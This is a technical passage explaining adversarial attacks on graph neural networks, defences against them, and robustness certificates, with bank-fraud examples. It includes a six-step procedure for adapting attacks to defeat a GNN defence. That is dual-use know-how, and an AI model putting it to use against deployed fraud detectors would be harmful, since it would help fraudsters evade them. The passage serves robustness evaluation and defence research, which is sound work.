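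Soft-Median-GDC uses a smoother version that is easier to train. It calculates the median of the neighbours' representations and gives less weight to neighbours further from it. When each node has a single number, it multiplies the usual weight of a neighbour at distance $c$ from the median by $e^{-c/T}$. The false neighbour above is at a distance of 11. With $T=5$, its weight is 0.11 times that of a genuine neighbour, and the weighted average is about 0.61. A smaller $T$ brings the result closer to 1, while a very large $T$ brings it close to the ordinary average.

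The method first replaces each node's edges with weighted edges to up to 64 nodes in its wider neighbourhood. This can protect nodes with few edges by giving them more neighbours to compare, but it adds a computationally heavy step before training.

Two other well-known defences rely on uncertainty or randomness. RGCN represents each node by a bell curve instead of a fixed list of numbers, and gives less weight to the parts of the representation with high variance. GRAND randomly removes the attributes of some nodes and mixes the remaining attributes along the edges over several steps. It repeats this to make several versions of the data, then trains a network to give similar predictions for all of them, so that no prediction depends too heavily on a few nodes.

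### What happened to seven published defences

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* surveyed 49 defences and attacked seven of them: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. The researchers chose the seven before running any experiments. They wanted to cover different kinds of defence, and usually picked the most cited of each kind. They left out adversarial training because it raised separate problems.

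The attacker knew the model, its parameters, the data and the defence. The researchers adapted their attacks to the five defences not yet discussed as follows:

| Defence | What they changed |
|---|---|
| ProGNN | Attacked several models with different random starting weights, left out the costliest part of training and started the search from a strong attack on a GCN |
| GNNGuard | Made sure that edges below the similarity threshold still had a gradient, and enlarged a tiny constant that made the calculations unstable |
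| RGCN | Applied gradient attacks directly, after enlarging a similar constant for poisoning |
| GRAND | Fixed the random choices during poisoning, used one version of the data per training step and started from a strong attack on ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Calculated distances to every node instead of only to neighbours, so that missing edges also had a gradient |

The experiments ran evasion and poisoning attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer, targeting either the whole test set or single nodes. The researchers tuned most of the defences to make them more robust without losing accuracy on the clean graph, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

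The researchers compared each defence with a baseline neural network that ignores edges. Changing edges can't affect this baseline, so if an attack makes a GNN less accurate than the baseline, the defender would do better to discard the graph. They plotted accuracy against the share of edges changed and measured the area between the GNN's curve and the baseline's accuracy. A larger area means a more robust model.

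Suppose the baseline is 60% accurate and a GNN starts at 84%. If an attack lowers the GNN's accuracy linearly to 60% by changing 8% of the edges, the area is ½ × 24 × 8 = 96. If an adaptive attack does the same by changing 5%, the area is 60, or 37.5% smaller. The GNN's accuracy on the clean graph is the same in both cases, but the adaptive attack removes its advantage over the baseline with fewer edge changes.

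Adaptive attacks reduced this measure by 40% on average, compared with changes designed for an undefended GCN. For single targets, the measure was the whole area under the curve. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons. Under the strongest attacks, almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, but less than their designers had reported.

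These results may still overstate the defences' robustness, because stronger attacks may exist. Researchers had been attacking GCNs for years, so their robustness estimates for the GCN are probably more accurate than those from the first adaptive attacks on each defence.

The study covers only changes to edges. Of the seven defences, SVD-GCN was the only one whose designers had also considered attacks on attributes, and in preliminary tests it was not much more robust than a GCN, even against attribute attacks that were not designed to defeat it. The researchers suggest label propagation as the baseline for attribute attacks, because it uses only edges and known labels.

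### A procedure for testing a defence

The researchers give a six-step procedure that an assessor can apply to a new defence:

1. Identify what the defence changes and which parts of it could block an attack. A filter before training needs a different attack from a new loss function.
2. Try simple attacks. Use edge changes that worked against similar models. For a single target, test every possible change to an edge at the target or one of its neighbours, make the most damaging change and repeat.
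3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. Start with a fast one-step method, then use projected gradient descent (PGD). For poisoning, calculate gradients through the training process.
4. Fix any part of the defence that gives missing, unstable or misleading gradients. Replace it with a smooth approximation during the search, or leave it out if it barely affects the predictions.
5. Choose a loss that rewards new errors. The tanh margin is usually better than cross-entropy for attacks on many nodes.
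6. Tune the attack's settings, such as the number of steps, the step size and the starting point.

The assessor should then restore the full defence and measure its accuracy on the altered graphs. Otherwise, the result applies only to the simplified model from step 4. The step 2 attack that tests every change needs no gradients, and it was often the strongest attack on single nodes.

Small choices in the sixth step can greatly affect how well an attack works. Training the model with the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent nearly always weakened the meta-gradient attack. Combining PGD with meta-gradients lets a poisoning attack undo earlier edge changes, and this usually worked slightly better than the original greedy attack.

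The researchers published the altered graphs from their experiments so that others can test a new defence more quickly. If any of these graphs removes the defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust, because an attack designed for that defence might still succeed. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs made specifically for it.

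### How remembering the clean graph can look like robustness

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the model while it learns. After each attack, it adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered graph:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker can produce from the clean graph $G$, and the sum covers the labelled nodes. The robust associative Markov networks follow the same principle, but the attacker's problem for a GNN is too difficult to convert into a single convex problem. Training therefore alternates between running an approximate attack and updating the weights.

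*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found a serious flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training. Those tests were transductive, so the model had seen the test nodes and their original edges during training, before the same graph was attacked.

A model can achieve perfect robustness in such a test by storing a copy of the clean graph and using it in place of any altered version it receives. Its predictions, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same whatever the attacker does. A bank that used this method would ignore every payment its customers made after training, including payments that revealed new fraud.

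Real models can learn something similar without storing the graph explicitly. Many earlier methods used self-training, where one model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second trains on both those predictions and the known labels. If the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, the second model learns what the first predicted for them on the clean graph.

Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with self-training, adversarial training, both, or neither. Most of the improvement in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and using it alone sometimes made the model less robust.

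They then used both techniques to train a more flexible model, GPRGNN, against an attacker who could make as many changes as the graph had edges. Its accuracy stayed almost constant even under severe attacks, because the model had learned to ignore the edges and memorise which label went with each node's attributes. In a conventional test, this would have looked like a nearly perfect defence.

Under inductive evaluation, a model gains no advantage from remembering the graph it was trained on. Gosch and colleagues kept the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for evaluation, so the model could no longer learn anything about the test nodes through self-training.

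### Adversarial training with flexible aggregation

Each layer of a GCN combines neighbours according to a fixed rule, so training can't easily reduce its reliance on them. GPRGNN learns how much to use information from different distances:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^k H\Big).$$

The matrix $H$ contains label scores that a neural network calculates from each node's own attributes, and $\hat A$ again holds the averaging weights. Multiplying by $\hat A$ once mixes in the scores of direct neighbours, and further multiplications mix in those of more distant nodes. The model learns the weights $\gamma_k$. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, its output doesn't depend on the edges. Other values let it compare nearby nodes with distant ones and reduce the influence of false neighbours.

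The limits on the attacker also affect what the model learns. On a small social network, a model trained against an attacker limited only by a global budget learned to ignore the edges almost entirely. Such a model would be very robust, but it would also miss useful evidence and could be over-robust.

Gosch and colleagues therefore developed LRBCD, a version of PRBCD that also limits the changes at each node. It goes through the possible changes from most to least promising and skips any that would exceed a node's limit. For most graphs, they set this limit at half the node's original number of edges.

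The table compares accuracy on Citeseer. The percentages in the headings give the attacker's total budget as a share of half the summed degrees of the nodes under attack. Each attack used the defended model's own gradients, and adversarial training used LRBCD:

| Model | No attack | LRBCD, 10% | LRBCD, 25% | PRBCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
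| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 64.2% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2% | 58.9% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

Flexible aggregation and adversarial training worked much better together than separately. Under the stronger LRBCD attack, switching from a GCN to GPRGNN added 5.5 points, and adversarial training added 10.9 to the GCN. Using both added 24.8. A model that can change how it uses neighbours seems to benefit more from adversarial training.

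The combination also helped on other graphs. Compared with an ordinary GCN at the 25% budget, it raised accuracy under LRBCD from 52.8% to 74.7% on PubMed and from 35.4% to 62.8% on WikiCS, a graph of computer-science articles on Wikipedia. On Squirrel, where linked pages often have different labels, it raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 33.8% but lowered accuracy without an attack from 42.0% to 37.8%.

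Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because it runs an attack at nearly every step. Gosch and colleagues used 20 attack steps for each update, after ten initial rounds without attacks. On the arXiv dataset, each round of training took about ten seconds and used less than 20 GB of memory, whereas an earlier method that considers all pairs of nodes would have needed several terabytes. The adversarially trained model withstood about twice as many edge changes as an ordinarily trained GPRGNN before its accuracy fell below that of a network that ignores edges.

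Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack used in training. On Citeseer, a GPRGNN trained against PRBCD kept 64.3% accuracy under a 25% PRBCD attack, compared with 60.9% for one trained against LRBCD. Under LRBCD, the PRBCD-trained model had 68.5% accuracy and the LRBCD-trained model had 70.1%. A defender should therefore choose a training attack that matches the threat model.

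This is better evidence than most earlier tests because the attacks were adaptive and the test nodes were new. However, the evaluation used the same family of gradient attacks as the training. EvA has since found more damaging changes than these attacks on several GNNs, so the robust models may also lose more accuracy under a different search method. Adversarial training also assumes the defender has a clean graph. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the model may learn to resist changes that would correct the false edges.

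### The 2026 benchmark

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* compares defences under more consistent conditions than most earlier papers. It tests six published attacks and a simple baseline attack against four ordinary GNNs and nine defences on six graphs, including citation networks and Wikipedia graphs where linked pages often have different labels. The study took 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to tune the models.

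For most graphs, the researchers divided the data in five different ways and repeated each evaluation three times. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation data, as a real developer would. The attacker could change one to five edges per target and used a surrogate model to choose the changes.

The table gives the average share of targets that each model misclassified on the three smaller citation graphs, for evasion and poisoning together. Every model had classified its targets correctly before the attack, so lower figures are better:

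| Model | Type of defence | One change | Five changes | Training time on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary GNNs | None | 27.8% | 52.2% | Not reported |
| GNNGuard | Removes dissimilar edges | 5.5% | 17.6% | 2 seconds |
| RUNG | Limits outliers | 18.8% | 33.2% | 131 seconds |
| GARNET | Rebuilds the graph from its main patterns | 18.9% | 45.2% | 3 seconds |
| GRAND | Randomises the training data | 20.3% | 40.9% | 6 seconds |
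| GCORN | Changes training | 21.1% | 34.9% | 55 seconds |
| ElasticGNN | Limits outliers | 23.4% | 43.9% | 5 seconds |
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes dissimilar edges | 24.8% | 50.9% | 1 second |
| RGCN | Models uncertainty | 28.8% | 55.6% | 4 seconds |

RUNG and GCORN exceeded the computing limit on PubMed, so their results cover only Cora and Citeseer. Training either of them once on PubMed took over an hour. A defender would have to decide whether their extra robustness justified the training time, especially if the model needed frequent retraining.

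GNNGuard has by far the best results in this table, but it was not one of the two defences that kept an advantage in the earlier adaptive study. These findings are compatible because the benchmark's attacker usually chose changes using an ordinary surrogate model. That attacker would favour edges between dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard removes. An attacker who knew about the filter could avoid such edges.

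The researchers also tried a version of PRBCD that attacked the defended models directly and found only marginal differences from the ordinary version. But they did not design a separate attack for each defence, which they considered outside the benchmark's scope. This direct attack corresponds to only the third step of the six-step procedure. It doesn't address missing gradients or other features that may hide a weakness, so a high rank in the benchmark doesn't show that a defence would survive an adaptive attack.

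The simple baseline attack chooses edges from the nodes' degrees and attributes, without gradients or a surrogate model. It was the weakest attack on ordinary GNNs in the citation graphs, but against defended models it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it was the strongest in 26 of 30 settings. A defence may therefore block a sophisticated attack designed for another model but remain vulnerable to a much simpler one.

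### Which targets and settings researchers choose

Many earlier studies chose targets as Nettack did, taking the ten nodes that the model classified with the most confidence, the ten with the least and 20 at random. Most nodes in these graphs have few edges, so this selection included few well-connected ones. The benchmark used 50 targets. It kept the 20 chosen by confidence, added the ten correctly classified nodes with the most edges and the ten with the fewest, and chose only ten at random.

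Across the attacks, ordinary GNNs misclassified only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets, while low-degree targets were much more vulnerable. Studies with few high-degree targets may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could change predictions in a dense network.

High-degree nodes are harder to attack mainly when the attacker can make a fixed number of changes. In the earlier adaptive study, the budget was a percentage of each target's degree, and the success rate no longer depended on degree. A bank should use whichever budget matches its threat model. If opening each new edge costs the attacker money, a fixed number is more realistic. If a customer with many payments can add more without attracting attention, a percentage may be better.

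The training settings of the model under attack also affect the result. In one comparison, tuning a GNN called GIN changed its average misclassification rate under a poisoning attack by about 15%. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes more robust on PubMed. An assessor therefore can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment and has to attack the model the organisation will deploy.

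Low attack success can also be misleading when the model hardly uses its edges. On the Wikipedia graphs, RUNG misclassified only about 1% to 2% of targets after one evasion change, but 12% to 14% when it trained on the altered graph. None of the benchmark's 13 models ignores edges by design, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of each defence's robustness a simple classifier that treats each node independently would provide. An appendix to the benchmark treats some low attack success rates on the Wikipedia graphs as signs of failed defences, which contradicts the main results.

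The evidence on larger graphs is weaker still. On the arXiv graph, only two undefended GNNs and three attacks, including the baseline, finished within the benchmark's 120-hour limit. The benchmark therefore has no results for any of the nine defences on this graph, which is itself small compared with a large bank's payment network.

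## Proving that predictions withstand a set number of changes

Instead of searching for attacks, a robustness certificate calculates a limit on the effect of all permitted changes at once.

For example, in the six-account AMN, the best labelling with account T as "fraud" scores 6.5, and the best with T as "honest" scores 5. Each edge adds either 0 or 1 to a labelling's score, so adding an edge raises each of these best scores by between 0 and 1, and deleting one lowers each by between 0 and 1. Either way, the gap between them changes by at most 1.

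Since the gap is 1.5, T keeps its label after any single edge change, and the bank doesn't have to test all 15 pairs of accounts. Two changes can close the gap, for example deleting T–F1 and adding T–H2. In general, if no edge reward exceeds $w$ and the gap is $m$, fewer than $m/w$ edge changes can't change the label.

The argument also applies to new accounts. A new account without edges adds the same amount to both best scores, so only its edges can affect the gap. One new account with a single edge can't change T's label.

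The proof also covers changes made before a bank receives the graph, which is useful because the bank sees only that version. If T has a gap of 1.5 in the received graph and an attacker changed at most one edge, T would have had the same label in the original.

An exact certificate finds the true worst case, while an incomplete one may underestimate robustness. If an incomplete certificate fails for a node, an attack on that node may or may not exist.

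### Bounding a network's output

A GNN passes its scores through a non-linear function $\sigma$ in each layer, so its score isn't a sum of edge rewards. One way to certify a GNN is to replace $\sigma$ with a looser condition that a linear program can handle.

Suppose $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the permitted attribute changes can move its input $z$ anywhere between −1 and 3. The relaxation lets the output $a$ take any value that satisfies

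$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le \tfrac34(z+1).$$

When $z=1$, the true output is 1, but the relaxation allows anything up to 1.5. The linear program then computes the predicted label's smallest possible lead over another label. If this lead is positive for every other label, no permitted change can alter the prediction, because the relaxation includes every real output. If it is negative, the program may have used an impossible output, so the result is inconclusive. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate of this kind for attribute changes.

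The linear programs for training robust AMNs can also be used to prove that predictions withstand a set number of changes. They too include every real attack, so if no labelling can score higher than the correct one in these programs, no real attack can make one do so.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) presents a related method that calculates a set containing every output the permitted changes could produce, then checks whether the predicted class scores highest throughout that set. The method allows small changes to the numerical attributes of nodes and edges. Changing an edge's attributes is a different threat from adding or deleting the edge. The test cases include models of electricity grids.

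### PageRank-style models

The structure of some GNNs makes edge changes easier to analyse. APPNP calculates each node's label scores from its own attributes, then spreads these scores along the edges. Its idealised form is GPRGNN's formula with fixed weights $\gamma_k=\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ and no limit on distance.

Let $r_v$ be node $v$'s own score for the predicted label minus its score for a rival label. With plain averaging, the final lead $x_v$ satisfies

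$$x_v=\alpha\,r_v+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}x_u.$$

This describes a random walk, as in PageRank. At each node, the walk stops with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The lead $x_v$ is the average value of $r$ at the node where a walk from $v$ stops.

An attacker who changes edges changes where the walk can go. If edges have directions and the attacker has a separate budget at each node, the choices at different nodes don't constrain each other. Bojchevski and Günnemann showed in 2019 that the certificate can then find the exact worst case efficiently by calculating every $x_v$, choosing the most damaging edges at each node, and repeating until the attack stops improving.

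A global budget makes the problem harder, because a change at one node leaves fewer changes available for the others. The certificate then has to use a relaxation, so it may no longer be exact. Its guarantee also depends on the model's linear spreading step, so it doesn't extend to an ordinary GCN.

### Voting over randomly altered graphs

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the classifier on each, and gives a node the label it predicts most often.

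Suppose each copy deletes every edge with probability 0.9 and adds none. Of all possible copies, weighted by their probability, 95% label account T "fraud". If an attacker adds $r$ edges, a copy deletes all of them with probability $0.9^r$. Those copies look just like copies of the original graph, so 95% of them still vote "fraud". The total share of "fraud" votes is therefore at least

$$0.95\times 0.9^{r},$$

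which stays above one half for up to six added edges.

The argument for deleted edges runs the other way. A copy of the original graph happens to lack the $r$ edges the attacker would delete with probability $0.9^r$. Only 5% of all the original copies vote against "fraud", so after the attack the share of such votes is at most

$$\frac{0.05}{0.9^{r}},$$

which stays below one half for up to 21 deleted edges.

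If the bank calculates these limits on a graph that an attacker may already have altered, it has to swap the limits for added and deleted edges, because deleting edges undoes an attack that added them, and vice versa. The attacker therefore could not have changed T's label by adding up to 21 edges or by deleting up to six.

A defender may also add edges at random, but a sparse graph needs separate rates for additions and deletions. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Switching each pair of nodes between linked and unlinked with a probability of 1% would delete about 80 edges and add about 39,000, nearly five times the original number. Sparsity-aware smoothing, which Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann introduced in 2020, therefore uses a much lower rate for additions.

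When both rates are above zero, the proof is based on the least favourable classifier that would give the observed votes. That classifier votes correctly on the copies that the attack makes rarer and wrongly on those it makes more common. If the attack adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$, the possible copies fall into only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, so the calculation is quick.

The same method can certify predictions against attribute changes. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) used it on Cora with separate limits for added and deleted attributes. GCORN, one of the defences in the 2026 benchmark, had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary GCN at every limit. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that a model labels correctly and whose labels provably stay the same under any changes within the limits.

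The defender cannot run the classifier on every possible copy, so they estimate the vote from a sample. If the classifier labels all of 100 sampled copies "fraud", the defender can be 99% confident that the true share is at least 95.5%. With 1,000 sampled copies, all labelled "fraud", this lower bound rises to 99.5%. The confidence level normally applies to each node separately, so a bank that certifies 1,000 accounts at 99% confidence could expect up to ten invalid certificates.

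Reliable estimates take a lot of computation. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) tested a smoothing defence called Bi-RS, which uses 50,000 random copies to certify predictions against injected nodes with 99% confidence. Certifying PubMed took almost 17 hours. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so the bank has to deploy the slower voting model.

### Certifying many predictions together

The certificates so far cover one prediction at a time. Counting the nodes they protect can greatly overstate the damage one attack can do, because the attacker may need different changes for different nodes.

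Suppose a bank has two separate copies of the six-account graph, with targets T and T′, and an attacker can change two edges in total. Two changes are enough to flip either target, so certifying each target separately guarantees neither prediction. But the best labelling with both targets as "fraud" scores 13, and the best with both as "honest" scores 10. Two changes can reduce this gap of 3 by at most 2, so the attacker can't flip both targets, even by adding edges between the two copies.

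Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, apply this idea to GNNs. In a two-layer GNN, a change affects only predictions within two edges of it. Let $R(n)$ be the set of nodes that can influence the prediction for node $n$, and let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes against which $n$'s own certificate fails. For attribute changes, the attacker's problem is

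$$\max_{b,\,t}\ \sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in R(n)}b_m\ \ge\ p_n\,t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r.$$

Here $b_m$ is the number of changes at node $m$, $r$ is the total budget, and $t_n$ is 1 if the changes near $n$ are enough to defeat its certificate. The predictions whose certificates still hold are all safe at the same time.

Finding the exact answer can take too long on a large graph, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables take fractional values. If two targets share no influences, each takes two changes to defeat, and the attacker can make three changes, then the solution to the relaxed problem is one and a half defeated targets. No real attack can defeat half a target, so at least one remains safe.

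The improvement was very large for attribute changes. On a 2,110-node version of Citeseer, the average certifiable radius of a smoothed GCN rose from 7.18 to 351.73 deleted attributes. With a relaxation certificate for each node and at most 21 additions per node, the average radius rose from 17.12 to 971.36 added attributes. Each collective calculation took less than half a second.

The average certifiable radius is an average of total budgets for the whole graph, weighted by the share of predictions that remain certified at each budget. These figures therefore don't mean that a typical node can withstand hundreds of changes. A total of 352 deletions is about one for every six nodes.

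Collective certificates can also include limits that individual certificates leave out, such as how many nodes the attacker controls or how many edges can be deleted per node. On Cora-ML, allowing at most one edge deletion per node more than doubled the share of predictions certified at a total budget of 1,000 deletions.

The method gives no benefit against added edges. An attacker who can add any edge can bring any node within two edges of any target, so every change may affect every prediction. This limitation matters in payment fraud, where adding edges is usually easier than removing them, although Schuchardt and colleagues describe additions as less relevant in practice.

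### Deterministic certificates

Li and Wang's AGNNCert replaces random copies with a fixed division of the graph. A hash function, which turns each edge's identifiers into a number, assigns every edge to one of several subgraphs. The GNN labels the target in each subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Changing one edge affects only one subgraph, so it changes at most one of these labels.

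Suppose 24 of 31 subgraphs vote "fraud" and 7 vote "honest". Each changed vote reduces the lead of 17 by at most two, so "fraud" still wins by at least 16 to 15 after eight votes change. This guarantee involves no sampling and holds with certainty.

Dividing the edges in this way protects poorly against a fake node with many edges, since each edge may affect a different vote. AGNNCert's other version treats every edge as two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. A fake node can then pass information to other nodes in only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote, however many edges it has.

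The division lowered a GCN's accuracy on unaltered graphs by up to five points:

| Graph | Ordinary GCN | AGNNCert, divided by edge | AGNNCert, divided by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Citeseer | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| Amazon computers | 81% | 76% | 76% |

It was also much faster than smoothing, taking about 45 seconds on PubMed. On an Amazon graph with 2.4 million products, dividing the graph into 80 subgraphs increased prediction time from 1.1 to 107 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72% to 68%.

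Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy in node classification against 200 changes. This needs at least 400 subgraphs, because the certified budget can't exceed half the number of votes, but the paper's default settings are 30 and 300 subgraphs. The version of Cora-ML that Li and Wang used has 8,416 edges, and dividing them among 400 subgraphs would leave about 21 in each. The model would then label most nodes almost entirely from their own attributes, so a neural network that ignores edges would be a better baseline than the two certified defences in the paper's comparison.

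Li and Wang say the guarantee covers arbitrary attribute changes, but their proof limits only a changed node's influence on *other* nodes. The target's own attributes appear in every subgraph, so a fraudster who edits his own profile may change every vote. AGNNCert also assumes that the attacker did not influence training.

### Splitting the training data

Voting can protect against poisoning if each vote comes from a separately trained model. The defender splits the training labels into groups, trains a model on each and takes a vote. One false label then affects only one model, so the certified budget is again half the winning label's lead.

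This works well for large image collections, but graphs often have too few labels. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided Cora-ML's 843 training labels into 80 groups. Each model had about ten labels to learn seven classes from, and the models' vote was about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN. When they divided the edges into more than 50 groups, the models had almost no connected nodes to learn from.

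Their solution adds artificial labels and edges within each group. For labels, it works as follows:

1. Spread the group's known labels along the edges and keep the 50 most confident new labels for each class.
2. Train a GNN on these labels and add its most confident predictions.
3. Train the group's final model on all of them.

To add edges, the method uses a preliminary model to predict each node's class, then connects nodes that probably share a class. A false label or edge still affects only one group, because the groups never exchange information.

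This raised accuracy without poisoning to around 80% when the method divided labels, 76% when it divided edges and 67% when it divided both. The result for edges is only slightly better than that of a network that ignores edges, which was 74% accurate on Cora-ML and 73% on PubMed. With 800 groups, each model had only about ten of Cora-ML's real edges, so much of the improvement over that network may come from the artificial edges.

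Even so, the method did better than PGNNCert, a 2025 certificate that divides the training graph in much the same way as AGNNCert. In tests with 60 groups, PGNNCert had lower certified accuracy than the edge-free network on every dataset.

The artificial labels and edges are useful only if neighbours usually share a label. On synthetic graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes with the same label, and worked well when more than 70% did. The label certificate scaled to the arXiv graph, but the edge certificate did not. Both assume that the attacker can't change attributes, which the hash function uses to assign labels and edges to groups.

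Gosch and colleagues also tried a poisoning attack designed for a single GCN, and it barely affected the vote. An attack designed for the vote might do much more damage, though no more than the certificate allows.

### Certifying the training process

Certificates can also come from analysing how a single model would respond to poisoned data. LabelCert, from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, does this for false labels. It relies on the result that a GNN with infinitely wide layers, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM). The SVM compares nodes using the neural tangent kernel, a function that depends on the GNN's design and the graph.

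Training an SVM is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. LabelCert replaces the inner training problem with these conditions, then rewrites the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the worst set of false labels for one node or for all test nodes together.

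The method is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, the guarantee holds with high probability if the layers are wide enough. It is also slow, and Gosch and colleagues put its limit at 100 to 200 training labels.

LabelCert's collective certificates showed that, at intermediate budgets, additional false labels often do little further damage. They also showed that small design changes can affect robustness. On a social network of karate-club members, one false label could reduce a GCN's accuracy by 50%, but a version without the non-linear function was much more robust.

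On a two-class version of Cora-ML, LabelCert and the voting method gave similar certified accuracy:

| Share of training labels changed | Voting method | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

The difference at 5% is too small to be meaningful, given how much the results varied. At 10%, the voting method did slightly better even though LabelCert is exact. This is possible because LabelCert finds the exact robustness of a different model, which may be less robust than the vote.

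*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents QPCert, which uses the same connection with SVMs to certify against small changes to attributes. It covers poisoning and backdoors, but not false labels or edges. Unlike LabelCert, it uses a relaxation and is therefore incomplete. The certificates were close to the best attacks for small changes, but less close for larger ones.

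When the attacker could slightly alter every labelled node, GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a neural network that ignored edges. Neighbours can therefore make a model provably harder to mislead through attributes, as they did for account T. On synthetic graphs, however, adding edges increased a GCN's certified accuracy against small attribute changes but reduced it against large ones.

### What a certificate leaves out

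A certificate covers only the changes in its budget. The proof for account T allows one edge change, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction if the owner also alters T's attributes. A defender who expects both kinds of change needs a certificate that covers them together.

A certified prediction can also be wrong. Suppose a fraudster has T's attributes but connects only to H1, H2 and H3. The AMN labels the account "honest" by 7 to 4.5, and this label provably withstands any two edge changes. For this reason, certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. Schuchardt and colleagues' certified share also includes wrong ones, so their Citeseer figures measure only how stable the predictions are.

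Large certified budgets can also include changes that alter the true label. The average node in Li and Wang's version of Cora-ML has 5.6 edges, so 200 changes are far more than an attacker would need to replace all of a typical paper's citations. A model that keeps its prediction after those changes may be over-robust.
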